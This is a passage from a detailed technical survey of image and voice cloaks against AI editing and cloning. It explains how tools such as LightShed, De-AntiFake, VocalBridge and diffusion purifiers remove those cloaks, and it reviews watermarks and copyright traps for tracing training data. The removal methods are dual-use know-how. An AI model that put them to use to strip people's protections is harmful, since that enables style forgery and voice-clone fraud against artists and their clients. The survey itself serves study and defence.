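The remaining argument for cloaks is that even a removable one may deter people who lack the time, skill or interest to remove it. PhotoGuard's developers put this idea in the title of their paper, "Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing". Hönig and colleagues found that removing a cloak with noise and upscaling took 217 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, or about 65 minutes for one artist's 18 pictures. Applying Glaze took about four minutes per picture, so removing the cloak took about as much computing time as adding it. This may put off someone who is casually trying out a dozen artists'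 styles, but it is unlikely to stop a forger who wants to copy a specific illustrator.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on whether the person would have published the images anyway. Both Radiya-Dixit and Hönig's teams worry that cloaks give people a false sense of security, so they publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. A weak cloak leaves those people worse off than no cloak. But an illustrator who has to show her work to find clients will publish it anyway. Cloaking takes her some time and slightly reduces visual quality, but it can still stop some copiers, so the case for using it is much better for her, provided she doesn't rely on it.

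### Learning a tool's pattern: LightShed

The Glaze team keeps its code private to make adaptive attacks harder. But anyone can run the program on a picture to get versions with and without the cloak. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such pairs.

Martin and colleagues describe the steps. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, learns to ignore what the picture shows and to reproduce only the change that the tool made. Given a new picture x, it produces an estimate of the cloak, δ̂. The software then measures the entropy of this estimate, which is roughly how much varied detail it contains. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the software flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate:

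x_clean = x − δ̂

This method is meant to remove only what the tool added, whereas regeneration replaces much of the picture with model-generated content. The method needs examples from the tool, unlike the general image models Pleimling and colleagues used.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detects Nightshade pictures with a true positive rate of 99.98% and a false positive rate of zero. They also report that it effectively removes the changes, works on Glaze, and can recognise several tools' changes with a single model. The detection rate does not measure how well removal works, because a detector needs only some trace of the cloak, while removal has to reconstruct it accurately enough that what remains no longer misleads a model in training. For Glaze, the decisive test would be a comparison like Hönig and colleagues', in which people judge imitations made from the cleaned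 pictures.

A developer who can detect Nightshade pictures may discard them. This protects the developer's model, but it also helps an artist who wanted to keep her work out of the training set. If the developer can also remove Nightshade's changes, the artist loses that benefit, because the developer can clean the pictures and train on them.

Martin and colleagues infer from LightShed's success that existing cloaks use only a small, regular part of the possible changes. They suggest making cloaks more varied, less evenly spread and better adapted to each picture. This can help only to a point, because only certain directions of change mislead the surrogate, and random variation in other directions would make the cloak more visible without adding protection. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, told the University of Cambridge that the team sees its work as "a chance to co-evolve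 defenses". Better defenses could help artists with future work, but they will not change the pictures that Glaze and Nightshade users have already published. By the university's count, people had already downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

### Purification by a different model

An attacker may be able to remove a cloak without knowing which tool made it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a cloak fails to work on a different generative model, that model can be used to remove it. Unlike a recogniser, which leaves the cloak in the file, a generative model that isn't fooled redraws the picture without it. The attacker can then use the clean copy in any editor, including the one the cloak was built to disrupt.

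The researchers tested PhotoGuard, Mist and four other cloaks on 2,100 editing tasks with portraits, objects and animals. They computed all the cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran the edits on that model and on version 2.0. Their main purifier was an image model with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned it to remove random noise from public pictures, so its training included no cloaked pictures.

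They then compared each edit with the edit of the unprotected original, using PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as two pictures become more alike. An increase of 3 decibels means the average squared difference between pixels has halved. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, purification raised the score from 14.7 to 17.5 for PhotoGuard and, for two newer cloaks, from 15.2 to 19.3 (DiffusionGuard) and from 13.8 to 19.4 (AdvPaint). Ordinary JPEG compression alone achieved part of this improvement, including about three quarters of it for DiffusionGuard, where the score rose to 18.4.

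These edits still differed from edits of the originals. Some difference is unavoidable because even harmless changes to the input alter the result. Unprotected pictures, for example, scored only 22.2 after JPEG compression. PhotoGuard's lower score after purification suggests that it kept more of its effect than the others. But the scores measure resemblance to one particular edit, and a forger may be satisfied with a different edit that looks good.

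The cloaks disrupted Stable Diffusion 2.0 about as much as version 1.5, so they transferred well between these two related models. The evidence that they fail on a different kind of model comes from the purifier, and it is consistent with Nasery and colleagues' tests on commercial editors, where PhotoGuard spoiled few edits even though nobody had tried to remove it.

These results also weaken the argument that the effort of removing cloaks deters misuse. Training the purifier took about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, and cleaning a picture took about a minute. Once one person shares a clean copy of the illustrator's photograph, everyone else can edit it without any extra effort. At a minute each, a company would need almost 17,000 hours of computing to clean a million scraped pictures, so cloaks still make bulk use somewhat more expensive.

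### Aiming at the purifier: AntiPure

AntiPure (2025) cloaks photographs that someone might use to teach a model a particular face. It is designed for cases where the copier purifies the photographs before fine-tuning, so it targets the purifier. It makes small changes that disturb the purifier's noise predictions, so that the purified photographs still spoil the training. One part of the method works on small patches and weakens the purifier's influence on fine detail. Another disrupts how the purifier adjusts its denoising to different noise levels.

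This closes a gap in earlier cloaks, whose designers mostly checked resistance to purification only afterwards. But the defender now has to guess which purifier the copier will use, as well as which model the copier will fine-tune. AntiPure is designed to resist purification by diffusion, whereas LightShed learns a cloaking tool's pattern and subtracts it. *Purify Once* did not include AntiPure among its six cloaks, so its results do not establish how well AntiPure would resist a purifier with another architecture.

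### Aiming at the vision-language model: DiE-VL

Zhao and colleagues' cloak, DiE-VL, attacks the vision-language model that several current editors use to read the picture and the user's instruction. The defender computes the cloak with an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as a surrogate, and does not need access to the part of the editor that draws the result.

As the vision-language model processes its input, it keeps a list of numbers for each piece of the picture and each piece of text. It reads the instruction after the picture, so a change in the pixels also alters how it represents the instruction. DiE-VL compares these lists for the cloaked and the original picture and minimises

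L = 0.4 · c_image + 0.6 · c_instruction

c_image is the average cosine similarity between the lists for the picture, and c_instruction is the same average for the text. The instruction has more weight because its similarity falls more slowly during the search. The software adds up this loss over four layers of the network. It also varies the instruction, the editor's background prompt and the picture size, and concentrates on combinations where the model still processes the instruction almost normally. Later in the search, it compresses and resizes the picture at random so that the cloak can survive those changes.

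The researchers cloaked 100 pictures and tried two new instructions on each, using two open editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. Another AI model scored how well each result followed the instruction, from 0 to 10. The strongest competing cloak was NullEdit, which also targets the vision-language model.

| Pictures | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 8.85 | 9.29 |
| Cloaked with NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
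| Cloaked with DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

DiE-VL's scores were 80.7% and 71.6% lower than NullEdit's, a large improvement, and the same cloaked file worked in both editors. But Zhao and colleagues computed the cloak on Qwen2.5-VL, which both editors contain, so the test does not show whether the cloak would work in an editor with a different vision-language model. They also tested no closed commercial editors.

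Compression also weakened the cloak much more against one editor than the other. In a smaller test of 50 tasks, DiE-VL's score on Step1X-Edit rose only from 1.30 to 2.10 after JPEG compression at quality 80. On Qwen-Image-Edit it rose from 2.00 to 6.52, compared with 9.38 for unprotected pictures. The search had included this level of compression, so stronger compression by a platform might weaken the cloak further. Resizing made little difference in either editor.

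The cloak may be more visible than artists would like. Its average LPIPS, the estimate of visible difference that LowKey also used, was 0.402, the lowest of the five cloaks compared. But *Purify Once* describes averages above 0.38 as significant distortion, near the upper limit of what people would realistically publish. Nobody asked viewers or artists whether they would accept the result. Computing the cloak also took almost ten minutes per picture on a professional graphics card.

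Zhao and colleagues did not test DiE-VL against deliberate purification either. Three of them had also worked on *Purify Once*, where a model with a different architecture cleaned pictures without any knowledge of the cloak. There is no particular reason to expect DiE-VL to resist purification better, since its cloaks were designed to survive only compression and resizing. The 71.6% reduction applies to a copier who uses one of two open editors and does not try to remove the cloak.

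## Protecting recorded voices from cloning

The illustrator's voice is easier to copy than her drawing style, because a cloning system needs only a few seconds of speech and no training on her recordings. Most voice cloaks target the part of the system that identifies the voice to imitate. They change a recording slightly so that the system generates speech in a different voice, but anyone who plays the recording still hears the illustrator.

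### From a recording to a speaker embedding

*AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) describes the usual steps in cloning a voice from a recording. The cloning system evens out the recording's volume and trims the silences. It then converts the sound into a mel-spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. An encoder divides the grid into short segments, computes an embedding for each, and combines these embeddings into one for the speaker. The rest of the system generates speech from this embedding and either a text or a recording of someone else talking.

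Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, write the aim of a voice cloak as

H(x′) ≈ H(x), H(M(x′)) ≠ H(x) and SV(M(x′)) ≠ SV(x)

Here x is the original recording, x′ is the cloaked one, and M is the cloning system. H is the speaker a human listener hears. SV is the decision of a speaker-verification system, software a bank might use to check a caller's identity. People should still recognise the illustrator in the cloaked recording, but neither people nor software should recognise her in the clone.

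An attacker using a cloned voice often has to fool only a person or only software. Someone who phones the illustrator's client and asks for money has to convince a person, while someone trying to get into the illustrator's bank account may have to get past voice verification software. This software compares an embedding of the caller's voice with one of the real customer's voice and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A cloak that shifts embeddings is therefore likely to affect whether the software accepts the caller, but it may have a different effect on what people hear.

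### Hiding a change in sound

Random noise with a strength of 8/255 is hard to see in a picture but easy to hear in a recording. Suppose the recording's values run from −1 to 1 and speech has a typical strength of 0.1. The noise, at about 0.031, is only 20 × log₁₀(0.1/0.031) ≈ 10 decibels quieter than the speech, so listeners hear a constant hiss. The illustrator might accept the hiss in a casual clip, but probably not in a podcast.

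Cloaks can use masking to hide larger changes. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, so a cloak can add energy where her voice covers it. It can also favour frequencies that people hear poorly. AntiFake discourages audible changes with a penalty, which Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TTS-Guard*, adapted and wrote as

(1/N) Σ_f W(f) · |Δ(f)|

Δ(f) is the strength of the change at frequency f, N is the number of frequencies, and W(f) is smaller where human hearing is less sensitive.

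Compression may, however, remove exactly the changes that a cloak has masked best, because MP3 and similar formats also use a model of hearing to decide which sounds to discard. Traditional phone lines cut off most sound above about 3,400 hertz. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) lists the distortions that researchers tried on each of ten voice cloaks. It lists MP3 compression for only four of them and a telephone codec for none.

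Yue and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how compression affects cloaks. Their method helps the owner of a speech model identify stolen copies, but it shifts speaker embeddings in much the same way as a cloak. It made models imitate a chosen decoy speaker in 96% of trials with clean files, and in at least 69% after heavy MP3 compression.

Background noise can interfere with cloning even without a cloak. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*, added ten kinds of noise, such as the sound of a cafeteria or a car, to the recordings they gave to 18 open cloning models. Many models then reproduced the voice less accurately, although about half still pronounced the text roughly as well as before. When other people were talking in the recording, every model's clones resembled the speaker less, and the effect grew as the other voices got louder. But noise is a poor substitute for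 a cloak, because it also bothers listeners.

### AntiFake's search and its first test

Like LowKey, AntiFake computes its cloak on several surrogate encoders at once. Yu and colleagues assume that encoders that represent voices well must pick up similar features.

The illustrator helps to choose a target voice. She listens to candidate voices and rates how different each one sounds from hers, because no computational measure fully captures how people perceive voices. The software combines her ratings with the distances between embeddings to choose the target. In outline, it then looks for the change δ that minimises

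Σᵢ Σₛ wₛ · D(Eᵢ(xₛ + δₛ), Eᵢ(target)) + λ · noise penalty

Eᵢ is the i-th encoder, xₛ is one segment of the recording, and D is the distance between two embeddings. The software adjusts the weights wₛ during the search so that it can improve individual segments instead of getting stuck on their combined embedding. λ sets how much the noise matters.

The choice of λ, which sets the noise penalty, strongly affects both protection and sound quality. In *Silence-the-Mimic*, Xu (2026) tested AntiFake at different λ values against FreeVC, an open model that converts one person's speech into another's voice. With a strong noise penalty, a verification system rejected only 3.3% of the clones, and software rated the quality of the cloaked recordings at 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a tenth of that penalty, the system rejected 95.0%, but the quality rating fell to 1.57.

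Yu and colleagues tested AntiFake on five speech synthesizers, including the commercial service ElevenLabs, and three verification systems. They generated 60,000 clips and kept those that passed verification and sounded like the real speaker, which sensibly avoided crediting AntiFake for clones that would have failed anyway. They report a protection rate above 95%, even for synthesizers whose encoders AntiFake had not used. They also tested how easy the tool was to use with 24 people.

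Later tests found that this protection carried over less well to other cloning systems. Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake against four cloning systems whose encoders it had used as surrogates, and two verifiers accepted at most 6% of the clones. For two other systems, OpenVoice and SeedVC, the verifiers accepted between 33% and 46%, although nobody had tried to remove the cloak. Two other cloaks, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, did not work against SeedVC even when the researchers computed them for that system. SeedVC takes information about the voice directly from the spectrogram as well as from the speaker embedding, so shifting the embedding was not enough.

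### Removing voice cloaks

Simple audio processing does little against these cloaks. Fan and colleagues tried filtering, smoothing, resampling and similar operations, but the verifiers still accepted, on average, about a quarter of the clones or fewer. A filter that removes part of the cloak also removes part of the voice, which the cloning system needs.

Regeneration with a diffusion model worked much better, but left the speech muffled. It also moved different speakers' embeddings closer together, which made the clones less distinctive. Fan and colleagues therefore added a second stage that restores the lost detail. They trained it on ordinary recordings paired with their regenerated versions, without using any cloaked recordings. This works because the cloning system represents cloaked and uncloaked recordings in much the same way once they have been regenerated. The second stage also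 uses a transcript to determine which speech sounds should occur at each moment, which is reliable because cloaks disguise the speaker without changing the words.

The researchers tested this on 25 speakers and six cloning systems. They used only clones that at least one of two verifiers had accepted without the cloak. The table shows the share of clones that each verifier accepted. Only the AntiFake results include SeedVC.

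| Cloak | Not purified | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% / 16.4% | 40.1% / 45.1% | 66.0% / 76.2% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% / 10.8% | 73.4% / 77.6% | 75.0% / 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% / 3.9% | 65.6% / 71.2% | 72.3% / 83.0% |

AntiFake was the hardest of the three protections to remove, and the second stage helped most against it. An attacker without a transcript would be only slightly less successful, since the verifiers still accepted 63.2% and 71.9% of the AntiFake clones made without one. Purification took about 1.4 seconds of computing per second of speech on a professional graphics card.

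Yue and colleagues also ran De-AntiFake's purifier on cloaked recordings. AntiFake's success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.41, and the rate for SafeSpeech, a newer cloak, fell from 0.95 to 0.49. A cloak succeeds in their test when a verifier scores the generated voice as closer to the decoy speaker than to the real one. A bank could reject a different share of the clones, because a clone can be closer to the real speaker and still miss the bank's threshold. Yue and colleagues wanted to show that their own method resists purification better, but their result agrees with what Fan and colleagues found.

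*VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, January 2026) introduced a purifier that needs no transcript. It regenerates a compressed version of the recording, then turns the result back into sound. Like LightShed, it learns from pairs of cloaked and uncloaked files.

The researchers tested five cloaks with six cloning systems and three verifiers. They measured the share of rejected clones that a verifier accepted after purification. With their best version, the average share ranged from 28.9% for SafeSpeech to 45.0% for AttackVC. For AntiFake it was 31.7%, compared with 39.4% with De-AntiFake's purifier.

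These figures can't be compared directly with Fan and colleagues' results, which look much worse for the cloaks, because the two studies measured different things. Fan and colleagues left out clones that would have failed even without a cloak. The VocalBridge measure can include these clones, which no purifier could make pass. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues also say that De-AntiFake's purifier needs full access to AntiFake, which would make it impractical. But Fan and colleagues describe an attacker who does not know which cloak the speaker used, and their training data included no cloaked recordings.

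VocalBridge can also work on cloaks it was not trained on. A version trained only on recordings protected by a cloak called GAN-ADV restored about as many AttackVC clones as the standard version did. It restored fewer AntiFake clones, 9% to 32% depending on the verifier, compared with 15% to 42% for the standard version.

Both teams then let the defender design a cloak with full knowledge of the purifier. One verifier still accepted over 80% of the clones after De-AntiFake's purification, and another accepted over 75% after VocalBridge's. These results are weaker evidence against such cloaks than they seem, because both teams used rough approximations of how the purifier responds to small changes. Fan and colleagues note that researchers have used better methods to defeat similar purifiers for images. One of AntiFake's developers, quoted in WashU's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*,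 expects AI to remain vulnerable to small changes of this kind.

### When verifiers and listeners disagree

Voice verifiers can differ widely in how often they accept the same clones. In one of Abbasihafshejani and colleagues' tests, VocalBridge purified recordings cloaked with AntiFake, and StyleTTS2 then cloned them. One verifier accepted 58.2% of the clones it had previously rejected, another 21.7%, and the third only 2.8%. A protection rate from a single verifier is therefore a poor guide to what the illustrator's bank would do.

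We can learn even less from it about her clients. Fan and colleagues asked 20 people to compare clones with genuine recordings and say whether the speaker was the same. Clones made after the two-stage purification sounded more like the genuine speaker to these listeners than clones made after other purification methods. This supports the claim that the purifier restores the features people recognise in a voice, as well as those that software measures.

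In the VocalBridge study, 27 people rated how good the clones sounded, and 75.2% of the ratings were average or better. But they did not judge whether a clone sounded like the person it was meant to imitate. A clear recording in the wrong voice could have scored just as well, so the test doesn't show that VocalBridge would help someone fool a client.

Neither listening test resembles a fraudulent phone call. On a poor line, a client who expects to hear the illustrator may miss differences that are obvious in a side-by-side comparison. The client may also believe a clone that verification software would reject, but someone who knows the illustrator well may notice an unusual rhythm or choice of words in a clone that the software accepts.

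### Newer cloning models and better-hidden cloaks

Many newer cloning systems have no separate speaker embedding for a cloak to shift. As Pal and colleagues explain, systems based on diffusion or language models often mix information about the speaker into the whole process of generating speech. Some newer cloaks attack that process directly. *VoiceCloak* (2025), for example, disrupts how a diffusion model uses the reference recording and diverts its denoising.

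Jin and colleagues' results on modern systems are more encouraging for cloaks. They tested 18 models, including recent ones such as CosyVoice 2 and Qwen3-TTS. SafeSpeech and a variant of it made most models' clones resemble the speaker less. Cleaning the cloaked recordings with DEMUCS, a program that removes background noise, improved the clones only slightly. In most cases, they still sounded less natural and less like the speaker than clones of uncloaked recordings.

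However, *RVCBench* tested only one countermeasure, DEMUCS, which was not designed to remove cloaks. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a purifier built to remove them would do much better. *RVCBench* also did not test AntiFake, and it measured how similar the clones were to the speaker, not how many would pass verification. It shows that some cloaks can affect current models, but not that they would work against a determined attacker.

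Xu's own cloak, Silence-the-Mimic, is designed to be less audible. AntiFake weighs noise against protection, whereas Xu sets a fixed limit for every frequency at every moment:

Y′ ≤ M where Y < M, and |Y′ − Y| ≤ c where Y ≥ M

Y is the original strength of the sound, Y′ is its strength after cloaking, and M is the level below which louder sounds mask it. The cloak can raise an inaudible sound as far as M, but it can change an audible one only by a small amount c. The software enforces these limits after every step, so it needs no time to balance noise against protection. It took one to four seconds per recording, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake at its official setting.

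Xu tested the cloak on 500 recordings from 100 speakers, with full access to the encoders of the four cloning models. One verifier rejected between 95.4% and 99.6% of the clones from three of the models, but only 65.6% from the fourth, TriAAN-VC. On FreeVC, Xu also tried four kinds of processing:

| Processing before cloning | Clones rejected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fewer levels of loudness (8-bit sound) | 99.6% |
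| Resampling to 8,000 values per second and back | 96.2% |
| Filtering out low and high frequencies | 91.6% |
| Rebuilding the sound from a mel-spectrogram | 91.2% |

The resampling test is useful because resampling removes everything above 4,000 hertz, much as a phone line would. But Xu did not test MP3 or a phone codec, which matters because the cloak hides so much of its change below the masking level. Xu also did not test the cloak against any diffusion-based purifier, including those from *De-AntiFake* and *VocalBridge*. Older cloaks also withstood most simple processing, but regeneration defeated them, so rejection rates above 90% here are no evidence that Silence-the-Mimic would resist regeneration.

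The test on ElevenLabs is closer to the illustrator's situation, because Xu could not see inside the system and had to compute the cloaks on three other models. Verifiers rejected 71.5% of the clones made from recordings cloaked with Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8% with AntiFake. Silence-the-Mimic protected less well but sounded cleaner, with a quality rating of 3.37 compared with 2.30 for AntiFake. Even with AntiFake, nearly a fifth of the clones passed, though no one had tried to remove the cloak.

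Yu's and Fan's teams both assume that the attacker cannot record the speaker directly, and Fan's team also assumes that every available recording carries a cloak. This is a demanding assumption for voices, because one uncloaked sample is enough to make a clone. Jin and colleagues found that clones improved quickly as the sample lengthened to 8 to 12 seconds, and only slightly after that. A fraudster could find a sample of that length in an old video, or phone the illustrator to ask about her prices and record her answer.

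## Marks in a person's pictures, recordings and writing that survive training

Copiers can remove or avoid cloaks, so tracing marks are meant to give the illustrator evidence of imitations that succeed. The mark has to survive training, which discards most of the detail in a file. She also has to show that a model trained only on other people's work would be very unlikely to pass the same test. Researchers usually express this as a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the model had not been trained on the marked files.

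### Radioactive data

An ordinary watermark leaves little trace in a model trained on watermarked pictures. A faint pattern unrelated to the answer doesn't help a network tell dogs from cats, so the network doesn't learn it. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, solved this problem by making the pattern help the network classify the pictures.

They worked with classifiers, networks that sort pictures into labelled classes. A classifier turns a picture x into an embedding φ(x) and stores a list of weights w for each class. It picks the class whose weights best match the embedding. The owner of the pictures draws a random direction u for each class, then searches for a marked version x̃ of each picture that minimises

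−(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

The first term pushes the embedding along u, and the other two keep the pixels and the embedding close to the original. The search works like the one for a cloak, except that it moves all the pictures of a class slightly in the same direction instead of moving a picture towards the wrong identity. A network trained on these pictures can use that direction to recognise the class, so its weights w shift towards u.

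To test a model, the owner computes the cosine similarity between w and u. A network trained from scratch arranges its embeddings differently from the owner's network, so the owner first uses unmarked pictures to fit a linear map between the two. If the model never saw the marked pictures, w and u are unrelated, and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their similarity averages 0, with a variance of 1/d for embeddings of d numbers. With d = 512, the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 would occur by chance less than once in 300,000 tries. The owner then combines the p-values for all classes into one.

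The researchers trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the pictures marked, they report a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ and almost no change in accuracy. This result depended on cropping each picture at random during training, which is common practice. When they trained the network on only the centre of each picture, the p-value at 1% was about 0.2, too high to count as evidence. The p-value also varied with the network's design, ranging from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.007 across three other designs.

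One per cent of ImageNet is almost 13,000 pictures, far more than most illustrators ever publish. The test also needs the model's weights, which companies often keep private. Without them, the owner can check whether the model makes smaller errors on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when about 20% of the data carried the mark. Training a second network to copy the model's outputs, then testing that network, reduced the share needed to 2%. Sablayrolles and colleagues also assumed that the developer would not look for the mark, and warned that analysing the embeddings would probably reveal it.

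### SIREN: a mark that helps the model learn

Someone who fine-tunes a model to copy the illustrator's style may use only her drawings, so her marks are much less diluted, but ordinary watermarks still fail. *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on watermarked photographs of one dog. The model drew the dog well after 100 to 200 training steps. Even after 500 steps, only about 50% of the watermark's bits could be recovered from its pictures, no better than random guessing. The researchers suggest that because the model can already draw dogs, it learns only what is distinctive about this one and ignores the watermark as irrelevant background.

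Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this in *DIAGNOSIS* by pairing a faint pattern in the pictures with a rare word in the captions. When Li and colleagues trained models with those captions, 92% to 100% of the generated pictures contained the pattern. With captions from an automatic captioning program, only 4% to 15% did. A copier who writes new captions could therefore defeat the method without knowing about it.

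Li and colleagues' own method, SIREN, looks for a change δ that makes

τ = L(x, c) − L(x + δ, c)

as large as possible. L is a diffusion model's error in predicting the noise in a picture x with caption c. The cloak Anti-DreamBooth increases this error, whereas SIREN reduces it, so that the marked drawing fits its caption better than the original does. The mark then becomes one of the features the model learns during fine-tuning, along with her style.

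The illustrator would send her drawings to a trusted service that trains two networks together for her, one to add the marks and one to detect them. The service computes the marks on a surrogate model and uses a formula for perceived colour differences to keep them faint.

If she later suspects a model, the service generates 30 pictures with it and compares them with 30 from a clean model given the same prompts. The detector scores each picture by its distance from a typical marked one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the share of the suspect's pictures and the share of clean pictures that score below the same level. Accusing the model at a significance level of 10⁻⁹ requires a gap of about 0.85, which would occur, for example, if 26 of the suspect's 30 pictures scored below a level that all 30 clean pictures exceeded.

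SIREN detected nearly all the models trained on marked pictures at this level, including three whose designs differed from the surrogate's. It also worked on two commercial services that fine-tune models for customers, where the researchers knew neither the model nor the training method. In one test, only about eight of roughly 830 Pokémon pictures (1%) carried the mark, and SIREN still succeeded 94.2% of the time at a significance level of 10⁻⁴. It did less well on celebrity photographs when few carried the mark, possibly because the base model had already seen those photographs, and a well-known artist might have the same problem.

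These percentages cover fewer models than they seem to, because the researchers drew each experiment's 10,000 samples of 30 pictures from a pool of 1,000. A rate of 100% therefore means that almost any sample from a tested model is enough to detect the copying, but it doesn't show that SIREN would detect almost any copier. The figure of 10⁻⁹ also depends on the choice of clean model, because the test responds to any difference in scores, whether or not the mark caused it.

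Adding noise to the training pictures or compressing them barely affected detection, though it visibly spoiled the imitations. The researchers also simulated a copier who got the service to mark some of his own pictures, then trained a network to remove that mark. Detection stayed at 100%, because the service had trained a different pair of networks for the victim. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had suggested that such secret variation between users might help cloaks. But this variation does not stop a copier from using a method that needs no examples, and Pleimling and colleagues later removed SIREN's mark with general image models.

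### Timbre watermarking for recordings

*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a mark for voices. The software converts a recording into a spectrogram and adds the same 10-bit message to the frequencies at every moment. The detector averages its readings over time, so it could read the whole message even after the researchers cut 90% of a recording. Because the pattern is present whatever the speaker says, a model trained on the recordings learns it as part of the voice.

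A cloning system changes the sound in several ways before and after training, so Liu and colleagues trained the embedder and the detector together, using a simulation of these changes. The simulation evens out the volume, reduces the sound to a mel-spectrogram and rebuilds a waveform from that.

They then trained three kinds of speech model on marked recordings and recovered more than 99% of the bits from the generated speech. For models trained on unmarked recordings, the figure was between 48% and 57%. They also tested two publicly available cloning tools, trained on ten short clips per speaker, and recovered 100% of the bits from one and between 90% and 95% from the other.

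The detector recovered fewer bits when the copier also had unmarked recordings. It recovered 96% when 75% of the recordings were marked, but only 66% when 25% were. A random 10-bit message matches any given message in at least seven places 17% of the time, so 66% is poor evidence against anyone, though Liu and colleagues still consider it effective. More clips may not help much if the model gets the same bits wrong each time. Ten bits also allow only 1,024 messages, so a platform with more speakers would have to give some of them the same one.

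A bigger problem is that modern systems can clone a voice from a single clip without training on it, so the model never learns the mark. *VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark in the information that such a system has to copy. It uses a neural codec, a network that compresses speech into eight layers of numbers. The first layer mainly holds what the speaker says, and the other seven hold how the voice sounds. VoiceMark adds a 16-bit message to those seven layers and rebuilds the recording. A system that reproduces the voice accurately should then reproduce the message too.

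The researchers tested this on three systems that clone from one clip. The table gives the share of bits recovered, followed by how often the closest match among 100 possible owners was the wrong person.

| Mark | CosyVoice | F5-TTS | MaskGCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre watermarking | 49.9% / 98.1% | 53.9% / 95.4% | 52.7% / 96.6% |
| VoiceMark | 96.4% / 11.2% | 97.9% / 7.0% | 95.7% / 14.1% |

VoiceMark is a large improvement, but even with 96% of the bits recovered, the detector may still identify the wrong owner about one time in ten. Anyone who wants to accuse someone would therefore need several clips or a longer message. The recordings also lose some quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners rated their similarity to the originals at 4.25, compared with 4.67 for recordings with a mark added directly to the sound.

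In a fraudulent phone call, the mark would also have to survive the call's audio processing. *CRAW* (2026) notes that call and conferencing software routinely runs speech through codecs and noise removers. It reports that marks added to finished recordings fail almost completely when these tools are neural networks. VoiceMark survived one neural codec with 98.5% of its bits intact, but its developers had included that codec in training.

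### Why writing leaves less room

The illustrator also writes a blog about her work, and language models may train on that too. Software can cloak a picture by slightly changing colour values throughout it, but she can change a blog post only by replacing words, and readers see the replacements.

The search for a cloak also relies on small steps. A language model has a fixed embedding for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A small step from the embedding for "quick" usually leads to a point that matches no token, so the software has no text to print.

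If 20 words in a 300-word post each have one equally good synonym, the writer can choose between 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the post. That is enough to identify a particular version, but swapping synonyms does little to mislead a model about what the post means, so text suits tracing marks better than cloaks. The writer could also add unusual characters that look normal on screen, but a developer can easily convert them to ordinary ones when cleaning the text.

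### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets so they could recognise copies of their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with invented sentences. A website owner can hide such a sentence in a page's code, where readers don't see it but a scraper may collect it.

To look for the trap, she measures how well the model predicts it:

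log P(s) = Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the t-th token of the sentence, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding tokens. A model trained on the sentence many times should predict it unusually well. But some sentences are easier to predict than others, so a high value alone doesn't show that the model was trained on the sentence.

She therefore needs a comparison, which she can get by generating 1,000 sentences in the same way, publishing one at random and keeping the other 999 private. If the model never trained on her page, each sentence is equally likely to be the one it predicts best, so the published sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If it ranks tenth, the p-value is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This calculation is valid however the model works, provided that she chose the sentence at random and none of the others became public.

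A fair test can still miss most of the models trained on her page. Meeus and colleagues inserted traps into books and trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Existing methods could not detect a medium-length trap even when it was repeated 100 times. When a 100-token trap was repeated 1,000 times, the AUC reached 0.75, meaning that a trap the model had trained on scored higher than an unused one 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

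An AUC of 0.75 is well below what an individual needs. If the scores of used and unused traps follow bell curves of equal width, a used trap would rank ahead of all 999 alternatives less than 2% of the time. The person would have to plant many different traps and combine the results, and each trap of this kind takes 100,000 tokens of hidden text, about as much as a novel. Larger models tend to memorise more, so traps may work better on them, but this experiment did not test that.

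### STAMP: several versions of the same text

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a method that needs neither repetition nor meaningless sentences. The owner has a language model rephrase each of her documents several times. Each set of rephrasings carries a watermark with its own secret key, so the sets differ systematically in their choice of words. She publishes one set and keeps the others private. If she suspects that a model was trained on her documents, she compares how well it predicts the public and private versions of each one.

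The comparison within each document cancels out how difficult its subject is, and many small differences can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that the model's average score for the public version is higher by 0.01, and that this difference varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 1,000 documents,

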